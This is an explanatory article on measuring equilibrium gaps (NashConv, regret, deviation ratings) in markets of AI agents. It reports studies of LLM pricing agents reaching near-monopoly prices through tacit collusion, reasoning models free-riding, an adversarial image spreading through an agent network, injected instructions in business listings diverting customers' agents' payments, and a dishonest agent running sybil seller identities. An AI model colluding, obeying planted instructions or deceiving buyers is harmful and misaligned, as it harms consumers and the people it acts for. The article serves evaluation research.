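At seller 1's true cost of 0.1, the audit estimated a regret of about 0.012. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was only 0.003, because 0.60 is close to the best price for a seller with higher costs. With a threshold of 0.006, seller 1 would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. The auditor therefore needs reliable cost information, which may require investigating the seller and its market separately.

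Language models can reach high prices without training for the task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

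The experiment tested two prompts, with 21 runs each. One warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices than the second and brought profits close to those of a monopoly.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, again with 21 runs. The results are averages over the last 50 periods:

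| | Competitive level | GPT-5.2 agents | Monopoly level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.79 | 1.92 |
| Profit per seller | 22.29 | 27.19 | 33.75 |

At these prices, an agent could gain by undercutting. If both charged exactly 1.79 every period, each would earn about 32.5, and either could earn about 36 by cutting its price to 1.61 while the other stayed at 1.79. The agents actually earned less than 32.5 because their prices varied. An audit with enough data could detect a gain of this size, but 300 periods would be far too few.

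The agents may have avoided undercutting because they expected retaliation. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the GPT-4 runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and had it choose again. Across 3,024 such tests, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The tests also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected its choices, but the opposite results suggest that the sentences' content mattered.

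Agents that keep prices high can themselves be exploited. When Fish and colleagues paired two agents that had different prompts, the agent with the prompt about increasing sales charged less and earned more than its rival. Both still charged more than the competitive price.

### The dispute over low regret

Regret measures how much more a seller could have earned if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. This assumption is questionable when the rivals are learning. In the example with random prices, the second seller could have earned almost 0.5 per round by undercutting the first seller, which always charged 0.5. But the first seller would then have learned to charge less, and most of the gain would have disappeared. The second seller's regret is high even though undercutting would not have raised its earnings for long.

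Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of collusion may need to change. In the equilibrium they describe, both sellers successfully pursue their own profit and neither makes threats, yet buyers pay close to the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition, under which a seller colludes if it keeps its price above its best response because of how rivals would react, even if this is the most profitable long-run policy.

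Each seller can comply with the stricter rule independently, since algorithms with low swap regret exist for any market conditions. If all sellers comply, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which in these market models means competitive prices. But one seller's low regret is weak evidence of the price buyers pay, as the first seller in the example shows. The rule can also penalise sellers who are not colluding, because an algorithm that sets prices badly has high regret too. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable, since sellers can choose from many algorithms that perform well.

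A pass also applies only to the record the auditor examined. The 2025 paper gives the example of a seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the seller passes, although the same software could have colluded. The paper proves that no test based only on observed data can rule this out.

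## What goes wrong with these metrics when many AI agents interact?

NashConv and similar metrics assume a fixed set of players with known payoffs, who change their strategies one at a time. Populations of AI agents often don't meet these assumptions. Many agents may be copies of one model, and agents can join or leave a market at any time and negotiate in ordinary language. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that a system can work as intended when developers evaluate it alone and still contribute to significant harm in a network of agents.

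### How the score grows with the number of players

In a public-goods game, each of $n$ players has one token and can keep it or put it into a common pool. An organiser triples the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who kept their tokens. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses a version of this game with the same multiplier and groups of ten language-model agents.

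If all ten players contribute, each pays 1 and receives 3, for a profit of 2. A player who keeps their token while the others contribute pays nothing and receives 2.7, so each player's best-response gain is 0.7 and NashConv is 7. With $n$ players, a token returns $3/n$ to the player who contributed it. When everyone contributes, each player can therefore gain $1 - 3/n$ by withholding, and NashConv is $n - 3$.

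| Players, all contributing | Profit per player | Gain per player | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.97 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.997 | 997 |

When the number of players grows from 10 to 100, NashConv becomes almost 14 times as large, although each player's incentive to withhold rises by less than 40%. Dividing NashConv by the number of players removes the effect of population size, but the resulting average hides large individual incentives more as the population grows. With 1,000 players, the average is only 0.05 even if one agent could gain 50 by deviating and the others nothing.

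For very large populations, researchers often use mean-field games, which replace the individual players with a distribution describing what the population does. If everyone follows the policy $\pi$ and this produces the distribution $\mu^\pi$, the exploitability of the policy is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; \mu^\pi) - J(\pi; \mu^\pi)$$

where $J$ is the expected payoff of one typical player facing that distribution. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022), a survey, notes that this takes only one best-response calculation, however large the population. The result also says something about real, finite games. According to *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), no player in a large enough population can gain more than the mean-field exploitability plus an arbitrarily small amount.

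How many players a game needs before the mean-field approximation is accurate depends on the game. In the mean-field version of the public-goods game, one token makes no difference to the pool, so exploitability is 1 when everyone contributes. That is almost exactly right for 1,000 players but too high for ten, where a player gains only 0.7 by deviating.

The calculation also holds the rest of the population fixed while one player deviates. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (2024) found this a drawback in a task where agents push an object. A best-responding agent's reward there still depends on the others, so a small gain from deviating may only mean that one agent can't achieve much alone. The paper therefore reports a second measure of progress.

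### When a better score means a worse outcome

In the ten-player game, each contribution raises the group's total profit by 2 and NashConv by 0.7. Ranking outcomes by NashConv therefore puts them in exactly the opposite order to ranking them by total profit:

| Number of contributors | NashConv | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 20 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody else contributes, a player who contributes loses 0.7, so universal defection is a Nash equilibrium and gets a perfect score, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models trained to reason tend to free-ride in a public-goods game where players can also punish and reward each other. Judged by the gap in a single round without punishments, these models would look better than models that contribute.

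Repeating the game helps only partly. Suppose the ten players meet every week and all stop contributing for good once anyone withholds. A player who withholds gains 0.7 once and then loses 2 every week. If the players care enough about the future, contributing is now an equilibrium too. But never contributing remains one, so NashConv is zero in both cases and cannot distinguish them.

A group can destroy a shared resource while no member has much to gain by acting differently. If everyone else is overfishing, for example, one agent's restraint may not save the stock. Researchers who study shared resources therefore often measure the outcome directly. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models manage a fishery, a pasture or industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models avoided collapse in only 54% of cases.

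### Many copies of one model

A best-response test changes one strategy at a time, but an update or a newly discovered weakness can change every agent that runs on the same model.

Suppose 1,000 delivery vehicles choose between two roads, and each journey takes one minute for every ten vehicles on the road. With 500 on each road, every journey takes 50 minutes. A vehicle that switched would take 50.1 minutes, so NashConv is zero. Now suppose 200 of the vehicles, 100 on each road, use the same navigation model, and an update sends them all down the first road. That road now has 600 vehicles, and the 500 that were already there each take ten minutes longer. MacQueen and Wright's vulnerability metric would include this loss if the update were among the strategies considered for the other players.

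Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one large set of models, every pair agreed more often than chance, and in another, 97.5% of pairs did. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors are equal in size, averaging three models with this correlation reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would. These models are now old, but the finding that more accurate models agree more suggests that progress alone won't remove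 the problem.

A weakness can also spread from agent to agent. In a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues (cited by Hammond and colleagues), a single adversarial image could compromise an entire simulated network of up to a million agents as they passed it on in routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) proposes an equilibrium concept for agents that resemble each other. It assumes that if one player switches strategies, each of the others makes the same switch with probability $b$. If $b$ is 0, this is the usual Nash test. If $b$ is 1, the players are exact copies, and an equilibrium must be the best strategy that all of them could use together.

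In the ten-player public-goods game, a player who withholds saves 0.7 but loses 0.3 for each of the nine others who does the same. Starting from universal contribution, the gain is

$$0.7 - 9 \times 0.3\,b = 0.7 - 2.7b$$

Withholding stops being profitable once $b$ exceeds about 0.26. Starting from universal defection, a switch to contributing gains $2.7b - 0.7$. The assumption about copies therefore reverses the comparison:

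| Starting point | Gain per player if only one switches | Gain per player if all copies switch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 0.7 | 0 |
| Nobody contributes | 0 | 2 |

Whether an agent should reason this way is controversial. Under evidential decision theory, it can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copies will do, while under causal decision theory it should ignore that evidence if it cannot influence them. The dispute does not arise for a company that operates all ten agents, since it can influence all of them by changing their shared prompt.

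Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models on a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. Without information about similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

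The models were bad at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. In a follow-up with five of them, only two largely ignored scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a public-goods game with more than two players.

Testing a model only against itself can be misleading about mixed populations. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) ran 529 ordered pairings of models through four games and found more cooperation between models with similar internal representations. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models and found that most cooperated no more with other opponents than with copies of themselves.

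### Agents without agreed payoffs

A language model may not treat the payoffs in its prompt as its goals. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change a game's equilibria, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that payoff scale affected the cooperation rate of all five models it tested. The language of the prompt and the persona assigned to the model also affected cooperation.

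If the payoffs are money that the agents' owners will receive, a gap still measures what the owners could gain. It is a weaker guide to what the agents will do, because an agent may take a profitable deviation in one language but not in another.

*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) defines equilibrium without numerical payoffs. Each player only has to rank their own actions for every combination of actions the others might take. When the others randomise, each ranking becomes a ballot weighted by the probability of that combination, and a voting rule picks the best response.

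Suppose that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. Under the Borda rule with three actions, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third:

| Opponent's action | Weight | The player's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | Paper, rock, scissors |
| Paper | 30% | Scissors, paper, rock |
| Scissors | 45% | Rock, scissors, paper |

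Rock scores 1.15, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.80, so rock is the best response. A profile is an equilibrium if every player uses only actions that win their own vote.

Gemp and colleagues suggest several substitutes for the payoff gap. One is the probability a player puts on losing actions, which is two-thirds here for a player who chooses all three equally often. Another is the margin of victory, the share of ballots that would have to change for the player's current strategy to win. This is about 3% for a player who always chooses scissors, because moving that much of the opponent's play from scissors to paper would produce a tie. For a whole sequence of rounds, they suggest measuring how often the vote would favour the best fixed strategy in hindsight over the one actually played.

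Rankings leave out the size of payoff differences. Suppose supplier X is one cent cheaper in 60% of situations and supplier Y is $100 cheaper in the other 40%. X wins the vote, so an agent that always chooses X has no gap, although switching to Y would save about $40 per order on average.

If numerical payoffs exist but remain hidden, Gemp and colleagues can still loosely limit how much a player could gain by deviating. They shift and scale each player's payoffs so that none is negative and the payoffs of the player's actions add up to at most 1 in any situation. In two-player games where these totals are always exactly 1, fictitious play with rankings alone guarantees that, in the long run, nobody can gain more than 0.75 by deviating. With the payoffs themselves, the limit is 0.5. The totals usually differ between situations in games, which weakens the guarantee from rankings. If the smallest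 total is 0.2, for example, the limit is 0.95.

They applied the method to 115 elections in which groups of four people chose a leader. Each person ranked the other three and stated how willing they were to lead, which gave each person 66 possible actions. About 30% of the elections were in equilibrium. In the rest, at least one person could have gotten a result they preferred by acting differently. Applying the same test to language-model agents would require rankings that stay the same when the prompt's wording changes, and the results on payoff scale suggest this may be hard.

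### Markets with no fixed list of players or actions

When agents trade using free text, nobody can list all possible actions in advance, so a best-response calculation may leave out the ones that matter most.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market developed mainly at Microsoft. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The largest version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's payoff is the order's value minus its price, and an order has value only if it includes every required item and amenity.

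The measure of success is how far the customers' total payoff falls short of what they would get by always choosing the cheapest suitable business. For a single customer, this shortfall is close to a best-response gain if prices stay fixed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum when the search tool showed them the three best matches. But with an ordinary search tool, lengthening the list of results from three businesses to 100 reduced total payoffs by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

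The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and accepted third offers far less often. An analyst who lists only prices and menus as a business's possible actions would miss replying faster, which may be its most profitable change.

Some businesses put false instructions to the customers' agents in their own descriptions. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, this often diverted all payments to the manipulative business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. A list of prices would leave out this action too, and the same text can work on every customer whose agent uses a vulnerable model. Bansal and colleagues note that their agents did not learn from earlier transactions, so the experiments don't show how businesses and customers would adapt to each other.

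Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods. In December 2025, agents for 69 employees negotiated in free text over more than 500 items, with no set protocol or human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran three parallel versions of the market. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

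Replacing one person's agent tests a deviation without requiring a list of every possible message. The price difference gives a rough lower bound on what people with the weaker agent could gain by changing strategy. The participants did not notice this difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

The list of players can be just as uncertain. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market with 12 buyers and 12 sellers, where one dishonest agent controls several of the sellers and advertises poor cars as good ones. When a seller's reputation falls below 0.3, the agent retires that identity and opens a new one with a reputation of 0.8. With three false identities, the agent received less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it received 10% to 17%, depending on the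 model the buyers used.

NashConv would treat the nine identities as independent players and measure what each could gain by changing its strategy alone. The agent behind them can change all nine together and replace any of them, so it has many more options than NashConv would consider. To calculate the agent's best response, the analyst would have to know which identities it controls.

A measured gap can also go out of date through routine replacement of agents. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot in which pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents colluded in three of five pricing markets. When a new agent then replaced one of the firms, it started with a price above the monopoly level, so the collusion ended but buyers paid more. In a second pilot with five sellers, agents whose memories had been wiped read the public record of trades and kept charging the old price. A gap measured beforehand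 would not have shown which outcome would follow.

### Ratings that ignore duplicate strategies

Copies also distort rankings of models. Suppose model A always beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with a win scoring 1 and a loss −1. If each model plays every entry including itself, all three average 0. If B's developer then enters a second copy of B, A's average rises to 0.25 and C's falls to −0.25, although no model has changed.

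Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, solve this problem by rating strategies with the gains that define a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). A strategy's rating is what a player would gain by committing to it instead of following the mediator:

$$r_i(a_i') = \sum_a \mu^*(a)\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is a particularly strict CCE, one in which players lose as much as possible by deviating. The algorithm first finds a joint distribution that minimizes the largest gain from any deviation. It fixes the ratings of the strategies that attain this gain, then repeats this for the remaining strategies. Each step is a linear program. No rating is above zero, because no deviation from a CCE is profitable. A rating of zero means that the player would lose nothing by switching to that strategy.

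A duplicate strategy doesn't affect the result. It only repeats a condition that the distribution already has to meet, and the mediator can divide the original strategy's probability among the copies in any way. In the example above, A, B and C all have a rating of 0 before and after the second copy of B is added.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks. They set up a three-player game in which two players each choose a model and the third chooses a task. Each model player earns the difference between their model's score and the rival model's, and the task player earns the size of that difference. Four models tied for first place because each was especially strong on some tasks.

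The ratings ignore duplicates among the strategies a player can choose from, but this does not address duplicates among the players. If 100 companies all deploy B, the game has 100 players whose behaviour may change together, and the ratings do not measure that risk. The ratings can also favour harmful behaviour. For example, in the public-goods game with ten players, keeping the token is rated 0 and contributing is rated −0.7.

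In another experiment, Marris and colleagues kept a population of eight strategies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with random new ones. In a general-sum game, deviation ratings reduced the population's CCE gap, while ratings based on average payoffs did not. The average payoff fell by a similar amount with both methods, so the smaller gap did not make the players better off.

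### Why a gap is still worth measuring

A gap detects incentives that a measure of welfare misses. When all ten players contribute, total profit is as high as possible, but each could gain 0.7 by withholding. If one owner replaces a cooperative agent with one that is more single-minded about profit, cooperation may start to break down. The Prisoner's Dilemma results support this concern, since eight of the nine models almost always took the individually profitable action when the prompt didn't suggest otherwise.

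Best-response tests can also catch some collective failures. Karten and colleagues simulated a market in which five firms with the same model sell one product for up to 365 days. A firm that runs out of money leaves. The table shows the results when each customer compared three firms:

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
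| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling at a loss, and the survivor then raised its price. A firm that loses money on every sale could usually do better by charging more, so a best-response test would probably have detected a problem during the price war. It might have detected much less of one afterwards, when the survivor had no rivals left to undercut it.

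A large gap shows that a seller could earn more by changing its price, but not why it hasn't. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language-model traders do not reliably reach the competitive equilibrium, so a price that looks collusive may be a mistake.

Researchers can cover more of these failures by reporting the gap alongside total payoffs and what groups could gain. For the ten-player public-goods game, Liu and colleagues' coalition exploitability, the largest average gain per member of any group, gives the opposite ranking to NashConv:

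| | NashConv | Coalition exploitability | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 7 | 0.7 | 20 |
| Nobody contributes | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When nobody contributes, all ten players could gain 2 each by contributing together. The most profitable deviation from full contribution is for one player to withhold alone.

Combining such measures into one number can again hide a poor result on one of them. Karten and colleagues give each model a score that averages four components: price stability with few bankruptcies, resistance to fraud, market survival and profit. A model that detected no fraud would still score 0.75 if its other three results were perfect.
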